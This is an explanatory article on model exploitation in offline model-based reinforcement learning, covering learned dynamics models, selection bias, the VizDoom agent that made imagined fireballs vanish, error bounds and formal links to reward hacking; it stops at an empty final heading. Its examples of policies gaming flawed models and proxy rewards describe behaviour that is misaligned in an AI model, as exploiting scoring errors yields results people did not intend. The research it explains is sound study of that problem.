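# Model exploitation in offline reinforcement learning, and correcting learned world models with human preferences

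## Learning a policy from fixed data through a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by collecting rewards. In the offline, model-based form, engineers fit a predictive model to a fixed set of recordings and train the program inside that model, so it never interacts with the real environment while it learns. The model is wrong in places, and training tends to favour behaviour that scores well because of those errors. Researchers call this failure model exploitation. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose a remedy in which people compare pairs of the model's predicted futures and pick the more realistic one.

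### States, actions and rewards

Most of the field works with one mathematical object, the Markov decision process, and a small maze is enough to show its parts.

```
S  .  |  .  G
.  .  |  .  .
.  .     .  .
```

A robot starts at S and has to reach G. The bars are a wall, open only along the bottom row. The *state* is the cell where the robot stands, one of twelve, and the *actions* are up, down, left and right. A *transition* is one step, made up of a state, an action and the next state. The *dynamics* are the rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier than s and a. In this maze, a move succeeds unless a wall or the outer edge blocks it, in which case the robot stays put. The *reward* is a number given at each step, here 1 for the move that arrives at G and 0 for every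 other move. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state.

A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, counting steps from zero. The *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, the shortest legal route (two down, three right, two up) has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53, because its only reward comes on the seventh move. A robot that could walk straight through the wall would arrive in three moves and get a return of 0.81.

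The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call the *effective horizon*. It roughly indicates how many steps into the future consequences still matter, and it equals 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy's return can exceed the effective horizon.

The usual way to find a good policy is to estimate what each choice is worth. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman update computes the worth of a move as the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best move available next:

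Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The E is an average over the next states s′ that the dynamics allow. In the maze, every Q starts at zero, and each sweep applies the update to every state and move. After the first sweep, the two moves that enter G have value 1 and all others are still at 0. After the second, moves into the cells next to G are worth 0.9. After the seventh, the value at S is 0.53. In problems too large for a table, a neural network (the *value function*) holds the estimates, and training moves its output for (s, a) towards the right-hand side of the formula. Both methods compute each estimate from other estimates, which is called bootstrapping, so an error at one state spreads back to every state that leads to it.

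### Why the data are fixed

The update needs the dynamics, or at least samples from them, and ordinary *online* reinforcement learning gets its samples by trial and error. The errors are often too harmful to allow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples: a robot cannot crash thousands of times, a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments, and a network controller cannot overload a production backbone to learn better routing. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that expense alone can also rule out trial and error, as in robotics and education.

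In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner trains a policy on a fixed dataset and runs it in the real environment only after training has ended. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the dataset. It may be an expert, a random number generator, an old controller or a mixture of these. D4RL, a common benchmark, includes recordings of simulated running and hopping machines deliberately made at several levels of skill. According to *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), the "random" data come from an untrained policy, the "medium" data come from a half-trained one, and the "medium-expert" data combine recordings from a fully trained policy with recordings from a weaker one.

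In healthcare, the behaviour policy is the past practice of clinicians. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, writes that most work there is offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable, and that a learned policy may recommend rare actions exactly where the records give it least support. More records of the same kind would not fix another problem Zhao raises, which is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the record only partly captures. In robotics, *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) describes fitting a dynamics model to a dataset, freezing it, and training the policy entirely inside it without moving the hardware.

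*Coverage* is how well a dataset samples the states and actions that a new policy would visit. Suppose the maze recordings come from a careful operator who always steered the robot along the same seven-move route. Excluding G, where the episode ends, the maze has 11 cells with 4 actions each, so there are 44 state-action pairs. The recordings cover seven of them and include no attempt to push through the wall.

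A gap like this tends to close in online learning, because the policy will try an untried action if it overestimates its value, and the lower-than-expected result is added to the data. Nothing corrects the mistake in offline learning, as Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

### The standard loop

Some offline methods learn values or policies directly from the recorded transitions. Model-based methods first learn a *dynamics model*, or world model, which is an estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) of the true P. The model can generate experience that the dataset does not contain, and it can be used for several tasks.

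The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Training maximises the average of log P̂(s′ | s, a) over the dataset. With few states, this comes down to counting. Suppose the floor in the gap of the maze is slippery, and the dataset contains ten attempts to move right from there. Nine succeeded and one left the robot in place. The maximum-likelihood model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gave the slip a probability of 0.001 would score worse, because the recorded slip would contribute log 0.001, about −6.9, instead of log 0.1, about −2.3.

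For a move that does not appear in the data, the same calculation gives zero divided by zero. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the data determine the maximum-likelihood model for the state-action pairs they contain and leave it undefined for all others. Chi and colleagues, whose algorithm uses a table of counts, treat every next state as equally likely when a pair is missing. A neural network instead extrapolates from its training data. The extrapolation is often accurate, and the whole approach relies on it being accurate fairly often, but no term in the training objective measures its accuracy.

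For a robot whose state is a list of joint angles and velocities, the network usually predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance. Practitioners also tend to train several such networks independently on the same data and keep them as an *ensemble*. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses seven networks. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a pool of 100, from which the training procedure draws a smaller working set.

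Once the model is fitted, each *imagined rollout* starts from a state drawn from the dataset. The current policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and this repeats for a small number of steps k. In the pseudocode of *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), a randomly picked member of the ensemble makes the prediction at each step. The rewards come from a known formula or from an extra output of the model. The imagined transitions go into a separate buffer, and each training batch mixes real and imagined transitions in a set ratio. Training uses these batches to apply Bellman updates to the value function and to shift the policy towards actions with higher Q. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, while the model stays fixed.

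The rollouts are short because errors compound when each slightly wrong state becomes the input for the next prediction. Kim and Sreenath measured this on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, where the average prediction error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 over the first ten steps. Their method cuts off each rollout when it stops resembling recorded trajectories, and the accepted rollouts averaged 6.2, 4.8 and 3.7 steps on three machines. The value function estimates the rewards beyond the cutoff. Short rollouts can still reach the later parts of a task because they can start from any recorded state, not only from the beginning of an episode. Ni and colleagues, however, routinely run rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and report results comparable to those of leading cautious methods.

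Imagined data can substantially improve a policy when real data is scarce. When Kim and Sreenath kept only 100 of HalfCheetah's 1,000 recorded episodes, training on the real data alone reached a normalised score of about 67. Adding their filtered imagined rollouts raised it to 88, close to the 93 that all 1,000 episodes gave.

A harder test is a task that the behaviour policy was not attempting. Yu and colleagues tried two such tasks with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an existing algorithm that follows the loop above with no further safeguards, and it outscored the best recorded episode on only one of them. For the first task, they took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored about 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO averaged 2,971. For the second, they did the same with recordings of a simulated four-legged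 "ant", which now had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded episode scored 2,312, while MBPO averaged 14, so it had learned almost nothing useful. Each average comes from only three training runs, and MBPO's scores on the jumping task varied widely (a standard deviation of 1,262).

### Missing data and real randomness

Rigter gives the standard definitions of two kinds of uncertainty in predictions. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the events themselves, so more data does not reduce it. The slippery floor is an example of aleatoric uncertainty. A thousand more recordings would give a precise estimate of the slip rate, but the robot would still slip at random. Whether the wall stops the robot does not depend on chance. That uncertainty is epistemic, because the dataset has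 no record of an attempt and a single one would settle the question.

A single Gaussian network can represent randomness through its variance, but that variance is itself only a fit to the data. The ensemble is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Its members start from different random weights and train on the same data, so their predictions should agree where the data constrain them and diverge elsewhere. Ni and colleagues measure *ensemble disagreement* as the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions for a given state and action. They illustrate it with a choice between two slot machines and a dataset that contains plays of only one. The members nearly agreed about that machine's payout, and their disagreement about the other's was roughly ten times as large.

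Disagreement can underestimate the error, though, because several networks can make the same mistake. In the ten-step HalfCheetah test, Kim and Sreenath found that disagreement changed only modestly while prediction error more than quadrupled.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

So far the reward has been a hand-written formula, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one. In the common alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two short trajectory segments, A and B, and picks the better one. A *reward model* R, usually a neural network, scores each segment and is trained so that its scores predict people's choices.

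The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives a 73% chance that the person chooses A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%.

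R is also fitted by maximum likelihood. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person picks A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way, nearly three times as hard. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who describe this standard method before changing it, also allow ties, which count half towards each answer. After training on thousands of comparisons, R replaces r in the Bellman update.

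In this ordinary use, the answers change the policy's objective but not the dynamics model, so they would not correct a wrong prediction about the wall. Almost every move to the right in the operator's recordings succeeded, so a network may well extrapolate that moving right succeeds at the wall too, and no recording contradicts that prediction. A policy trained inside that model would take the three-move route, with a predicted return of 0.81, but the real robot would push against the wall and receive no reward.

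A person watching the imagined rollout would spot the error at once, because people know that walls are solid without learning it from the operator's log. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use a very similar maze, where the path through a wall takes three steps and the path around it takes seven, and ask whether one can correct a world model's dynamics without collecting more demonstrations. The more general question is whether a person who sees only imagined rollouts can supply what the dataset lacks.

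## How a policy finds and uses the model's errors

The operator's recordings of the maze cover 7 of its 44 state-action pairs, but a neural network fitted to them gives a prediction for all 44. Some of the other 37 predictions will wrongly lower the robot's imagined return, for example by putting a wall across an open cell. Others will wrongly raise it, like the one that lets the robot walk through the real wall. Training compares policies by their imagined return, so the robot learns to go around the imaginary wall and through the real one. In the real maze, avoiding the imaginary wall at most makes the robot miss a better route, but the real wall stops it.

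A policy also has to leave the recorded states and actions to learn good behaviour that the recordings lack (Clark, Chung and colleagues, 2022, *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The places where it could improve on the behaviour policy are therefore also those where the data are thin and the model is least reliable. Offline, no real trial corrects a false prediction, so each update makes the actions that lead to it more likely.

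*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports this drift for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. A policy trained in a learned model with no penalty for uncertainty reached a higher imagined reward than penalised policies did, and it visited more of the states where the model was uncertain.

### A hundred plans of equal value

This can happen even if the model's errors are not optimistic on average. Suppose a planner chooses among 100 plans, each with a true value of 10. The model predicts each plan's value with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 95 plans that stay close to the recorded data, and a standard deviation of 5 for the other five, which pass through poorly covered states. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction.

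The largest of 95 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.49, so the best prediction among the well-covered plans is typically

10 + 0.5 × 2.49 ≈ 11.2

A poorly covered plan beats that if its error exceeds about 1.2, which is only a quarter of its standard deviation. The chance of this is about 40%. The chance that at least one of the five manages it is

1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.92

The largest of five standard normal draws averages 1.16, so the best prediction among the poorly covered plans averages

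10 + 5 × 1.16 ≈ 15.8

Poorly covered plans make up 5% of the list, but the planner chooses one about 92% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the chosen plan's predicted value is about 15.9, and its true value is 10. The overestimate comes entirely from choosing the maximum, because the prediction for a randomly chosen plan would be right on average.

So far the planner's estimates have been inaccurate, but its choices have been no worse for it, because every plan has the same true value. If the five poorly covered plans instead have a true value of 5, and nothing else changes, the planner still picks one of them about 43% of the time. Each time it does, it gets half of what almost any other plan would have given.

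The overestimate grows as more plans are compared. With 1,000 plans in the same proportions, all again worth 10, the winner's predicted value rises to about 21. These figures don't carry over directly to real training, which adjusts a network's weights instead of choosing from a list, and where similar policies tend to share the same errors. But a training run still compares a very large number of policy variations, and it also favors those whose value the model overestimates.

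### The VizDoom experiment

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The game was a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

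Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory that carries over from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The controller, a very small network with 1,088 parameters, then trained on these predictions alone.

In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. If a fireball did start to form, the agent made it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither is possible in the real game. The controller also received the predictive network's memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. That made it easier for training to find movements that pushed the memory into a state without fireballs.

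Their countermeasure was to make the learned game more random. The predictive network outputs a mixture of several Gaussians, so it can represent separate possibilities, such as a monster that shoots and one that does not. A *temperature* setting τ controls how much randomness goes into each sampled outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then ran it for 100 episodes of the real game:

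| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | n/a | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly always survived to the end of the learned game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the original, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. A trick that needs one exact response from the model stops working when the response is noisy. But too much noise also keeps the agent from learning anything useful, and at 1.30 the real score fell again.

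Raising the temperature is an imprecise remedy because it adds randomness to every prediction, including those that the data support well. The right temperature is also hard to choose strictly offline, where the only scores available are from the learned game. Of the five settings, 0.10 scored highest in the learned game but lowest in the real one, where 1.15 scored highest.

### Compounding error and short rollouts

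*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why errors in a robot video model grow over a rollout. First, the model conditions on frames it generated itself, which amplifies small early mistakes. Second, as the policy learns, its actions drift away from those in the model's training data. Replaying a recorded action sequence would expose the model to the first problem but not the second, so a model can do well in a replay test and still fail during policy training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes the similar point that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

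Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how much these errors could cost. Theirs is the paper that introduced MBPO, which Yu and colleagues later tried offline. For a policy that trains on full-length rollouts, they proved that

true return ≥ imagined return − 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The model error ε_m is the average total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next step, over states that the data-collecting policy visits. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The policy shift ε_π is the total variation distance between the action distributions of the new and data-collecting policies, at the state where they differ most.

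Even with no policy shift, the guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With a maximum reward of 1, a model error of 1% and γ = 0.9, the true return may fall short of the imagined one by up to 1.8, when the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the permitted shortfall is 198, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100, so the guarantee is vacuous.

Janner and colleagues therefore analysed *branched* rollouts, which start from a state that an earlier policy really reached and run for only k imagined steps. Two of the terms in their bound combine, and the possible shortfall becomes

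2·r_max·[ ε_π·γᵏ/(1−γ)² + k·ε_m′/(1−γ) ]

where ε_m′ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. The ε_π term is there because the starting states come from the old policy, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The ε_m′ term grows with every imagined step. Going from no imagined steps to one lowers the ε_π term by ε_π/(1−γ) and raises the other by ε_m′/(1−γ). A first step in the model therefore improves the guarantee only if the model's error under the new policy is smaller than the policy shift.

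Without any assumption about how well the model generalises, the proof has to use the worst-case value of ε_m′, which is ε_m + 2ε_π. The best rollout length is then zero, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues checked how pessimistic this was by training models on data from one policy and testing them on policies from later in training. The error increased as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly for models trained on more data. If the measured error is low enough, the best rollout length is above zero.

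Short rollouts also worked best in their experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and a fixed length of 1 step gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate but produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also tested directly for exploitation by comparing a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment. The two were highly correlated on Hopper, and across all their environments the model tended to underestimate the real return.

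This is good evidence that short rollouts can prevent exploitation, but only for online learning. Janner and colleagues ran MBPO while collecting real data with the current policy, and that data kept correcting the model. On a fixed dataset, the same algorithm learned almost nothing useful in Yu and colleagues' angled-running task. Clark and colleagues trained HalfCheetah policies offline with 10-step rollouts and no uncertainty penalty. When they ran those policies for full 1,000-step episodes in ordinary learned models, the predicted returns were extreme.

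Current robot systems still keep rollouts short. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows at most two consecutive imagined interactions from each recorded state, each covering a short sequence of actions, and cites error accumulation as the reason. When sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, the robot succeeded in 85% of real trials, compared with 35% for the starting policy. Training still needed a large share of recorded data. In one comparison, the success rate was 50% when recorded data made up 60% of the training data and 5% when it made up 10%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can still produce physically implausible transitions in rare or underrepresented situations. Short rollouts also create a problem that would remain even if the model were perfect.

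### Measured gaps in robotics

In an experiment that closely matches the offline setting, Li, Krause and Hutter (*Offline Robotic World Model*, 2025) fitted a model to recordings of the ANYmal D robot following speed commands. They then trained new policies inside the model, with penalties of various strengths for entering states where its predictions were uncertain. Under weak penalties, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it. The robot often struggled to stay stable, collided with things or did not walk at all. Strong penalties made the policies too cautious.

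That result is a matter of curves and descriptions. The clearest recent figures for both sides of the gap come from tests that fed a learned model actions from elsewhere, without training a policy in it. *DreamTrue* (2026) took 240 action sequences from four policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. People judged whether the model's generated videos showed success, and a physics simulator supplied the true outcomes. Over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the best-fitting line for the baseline predictions was

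predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

On this line, a policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that truly succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The overestimate is largest for the weakest policies. In the generated videos, failed grasps often turned into completed tasks.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger discrepancy on a physical robot arm. They altered successful demonstrations of a cup-moving task and collected 30 action sequences that failed when the arm carried them out. For 27 of the 30, a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. The model in effect predicted a 90% success rate when the true rate was 0%. Thin coverage is a plausible cause, since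 the fine-tuning data contained no failures. Because the test included only sequences that failed, the 90% does not estimate how much the model would overrate a typical policy.

Both tests show how many mistakes the model makes, but they don't show exploitation, because nothing had searched for those mistakes. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a policy's actions fail to pick up a cup in the simulator, while the world model's video shows the cup being lifted and emptied. Updating the policy on that video would reinforce the failed grasp.

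Other results are more encouraging. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a model trained on a robot's autonomous play predicted success rates that correlated with real ones at 0.88 across a range of policies. The model therefore mostly ranked the policies correctly, though it could still have overrated them all by the same amount. Training in a flawed model can also help. Jiang and colleagues tested WMPO, an earlier method that, by their account, does not explicitly deal with hallucinated dynamics. It raised real successes from 46 to 58 out of 90 on one robot arm, and from 14 to 17 out of 90 on a second, noisier arm, where the difference could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that hallucination misled the training, but the real success rate cannot show this without the success rate in the model for comparison.

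### Other failures that look similar

Model-free offline methods have a closely related problem with their value estimates. The Bellman update takes the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions, including ones the dataset never shows in s′. If four actions are each worth 0.5 and the network's estimates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the update uses 0.7, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. This is the same selection effect as with the hundred plans, but s′ is a recorded state, so the error is in what an action is worth, not in where it leads.

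Model-based methods also train a value function, so they can suffer from both problems at once. In some of Clark and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, the value estimates became wildly wrong. The researchers sometimes found absurd predicted rewards within the first 5 to 10 imagined steps. These rewards could explain the errors, but value estimates also became unstable without them.

A wrong reward function can cause bad behaviour even when the world model's predictions are all correct. Suppose the engineers wanted the maze robot to carry a cup of water to G but rewarded it only for arriving. A robot that rushes and spills the water still collects its full reward in the real maze. Running the policy there therefore helps distinguish a wrong reward function from model exploitation, because the reward stays high in the first case and drops in the second. The distinction is less clear in systems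 that judge success from generated images. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how hallucinated images bias reward signals. In such a system, the reward model may correctly recognise the success shown in an image even though that success never happened.

Many of a learned model's prediction errors have nothing to do with exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game never fired, whatever the agent did. The model was badly wrong, but the agent's behaviour had not caused the error, and almost any policy would have earned a near-perfect score. The vanishing fireballs were different because they depended on particular movements, which training had favoured for their effect on the score. An error that raised every policy's score by the same amount would be harmless in this respect, since the best policy would still rank first. The formal definition in *Imperfect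 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore ignores the size of the error and depends on whether the model ever ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round.

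## When an imperfect model reverses the ranking of policies

In the real maze, going around the wall has a return of 0.53, while heading straight for G has a return of 0 because the robot pushes against the wall forever. In a learned model without the wall, going around still has a return of 0.53, but heading straight for G has a return of 0.81. The two policies therefore rank in opposite orders in the real maze and the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy wrote with Whitammer and Abel two months before *RENEW*, defines model exploitation as this kind of reversal.

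Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true dynamics, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the learned model, with the same rewards, starting states and discount factor. The true dynamics and the model are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

A reversal of 0.0001 counts as much as a reversal of 50. The definition also applies equally to an excellent policy that the model undervalues and a bad one that it overvalues, although training in the model is much more likely to end up at the bad one.

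Two kinds of model avoid reversals by definition. A *trivial* model gives every policy the same value. For example, if the learned maze had a wall with no gap, no policy would reach G and all of them would be worth 0. An *equivalent* model orders every pair of policies as the real environment does, including ties, even if all its values are wrong.

Whether a model is equivalent depends on which policies are being compared. Suppose the learned maze has its wall in the right place but wrongly predicts that every move fails half the time. This lowers the value of every route, but shorter routes still beat longer ones, so the model is equivalent to the real maze as long as the robot never randomises. Suppose one policy zigzags through every cell and reaches G in 11 moves, while another flips a coin at S and either takes the seven-move route or walks up to the wall and pushes against it forever.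 The zigzag is worth more in the real maze (0.35 against 0.27), but the coin flip is worth more in the model (0.14 against 0.12), because failed moves add more delay to a long route than to a short one.

### Why large sets of policies contain reversals

The paper's main theorem generalises this example. If a set of policies contains an *open* subset, then any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models are exploitable on that set. A subset is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities. The set of all policies contains an open subset, but a finite list of policies does not.

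The proof relies on how a small change to the policy affects the real and imagined returns. Suppose the change involves two action probabilities. Raising the first increases the real return at a rate of 2 and the imagined return at a rate of 1, while raising the second increases them at rates of 1 and 2. These rates give gradients of (2, 1) for the real return and (1, 2) for the imagined return. Raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes the real return by about +0.01 and the imagined return by about −0.01, so the policies before and after this step are a reversed pair. Such a step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

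So a reversal could be absent only if the gradients pointed the same way at every policy in the open subset. The paper proves that the two models are then equivalent. A policy's return comes from solving a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If two such functions have parallel gradients throughout a small region, their gradients are parallel everywhere. All policies with the same real return form a connected surface, and because the gradients are parallel, the imagined return is also constant along that surface. The imagined return therefore depends only on the real return and always rises with it, so both put the policies in the same order.

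Reversals can also affect policies that a sensible training run would produce. The theorem applies to the policies within any fixed margin of the best return, however small, because they contain an open subset. It applies for the same reason to the policies that choose one action at least 99.9% of the time in every state.

### Reward hacking and finite sets

The definition adapts one from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They keep the dynamics fixed and compare two reward functions, the true one and a stand-in, or *proxy*. The reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

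Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then scores 0.5 and always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, although their true values are 0.5 and 1.

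Skalse and colleagues had already proved that interesting unhackable rewards don't exist on policy sets with an open subset. Their argument also works for dynamics models if policies can change their behaviour over time. Suppose there is no reversal. Then the real environment and the model share a best policy and a worst policy. A mixture of the two flips a weighted coin at the start to choose which one to follow. As the weight shifts towards the best policy, the mixture's real and imagined returns both rise linearly. Any other policy matches the mixture's real return at one weight and its imagined return at some weight. If those weights differed, the mixture with a weight halfway between them would form a reversed pair with that policy. The weights must therefore match for every policy, which makes the model equivalent.

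For policies that follow the same rule at every step, the argument about rewards relies on the return being linear in the reward function, so that doubling every reward doubles every return. The return is not linear in the dynamics, because changing them alters which states the policy visits later. The gradient proof avoids this difficulty and covers reward hacking as a special case.

Every case of model exploitation also yields a case of reward hacking. Given two policies whose ranking the model reverses, we can define a new reward for each state-action pair as how often the truly worse policy visits it minus how often the better policy does, counting visits under the true dynamics and discounting later ones. The worse policy always scores higher under this reward, so the new reward and the original one are hackable. In the maze, the new reward would reward the robot for pushing against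 the wall and penalize it for going around. Nobody would choose such a reward, so the result connects the two theories but gives no method for repairing a model.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a left button, another rewards pressing a right button, and neither depends on the state. This pair is hackable, but each policy's return is the same under every dynamics model, so no wrong model could reverse the ranking of policies.

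Results for finite sets of policies are less settled. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any finite set, each reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to that theorem and shows that the same guarantee fails for dynamics models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, one never earns anything, and one earns 1 only while it is in the first state. The third policy ranks between the other two under any dynamics, so every pair of models is equivalent.

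No model of the task in this counterexample can be exploited. The counterexample therefore rules out a general existence guarantee, but it does not show that exploitation is inevitable on finite sets. Exploitation can still occur on a finite set, as it does with the two maze policies at the start of this section, whose ranking the model reverses. The paper leaves open which conditions on a task and a finite set would guarantee an interesting unexploitable pair.

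Some practical questions require comparing only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a no-hacking result that covers only a reference policy and the best policy under the current learned reward. In offline RL, the corresponding question is whether the model wrongly ranks the newly trained policy above the behaviour policy.

### Reversals above a tolerance

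Since tiny reversals rarely matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. The true dynamics and the model are *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies,

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε

In the actual maze, going around the wall is better than going through it by 0.53, but in the model, going through it is better by 0.28. The pair of policies is therefore ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.28.

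For a given tolerance, the paper derives the longest effective horizon at which no model with a given error can be ε-exploitable. The starting point is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits how far a policy's imagined return can be from its real one. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon, and suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states at the state-action pair where it is greatest. The original lemma gives

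|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ δ·h·(h−1)

With an error of 1% and a horizon of 100, this allows a difference of 99, while returns range only from 0 to 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the looseness to the way the usual proof accumulates errors. It lets the model misplace a further 1% of the total probability at every step, so after 100 steps all of it is in the wrong place, and the proof keeps adding more. But a model can only misplace probability that is still in the right place. After t steps, the true and predicted distributions therefore still overlap by at least (1−δ)ᵗ, which is 37% after 100 steps. The expected reward at step t can differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ, and adding up these differences with discounting gives

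|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h / (1 + (h−1)δ)

For the same error and horizon, B is about 49.7. Lobel and Parr also built a pair of environments that differ by exactly this much, so no smaller bound always holds.

If a pair of policies is reversed by more than ε, adding the two inequalities in the definition gives

[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε

Neither bracket can exceed B, so B must be greater than ε. A horizon short enough to keep B at or below ε therefore rules out such a reversal. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*:

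H(ε, δ) = ((1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 |

A horizon of exactly 100 requires δ to be 1/99², or about 0.0001. Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate, partly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the highest possible return grows with the horizon. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the highest possible return, the largest allowed error is about 0.011 at a horizon of 11 and 0.0011 at a horizon of 100.

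### Checking the formula on two states

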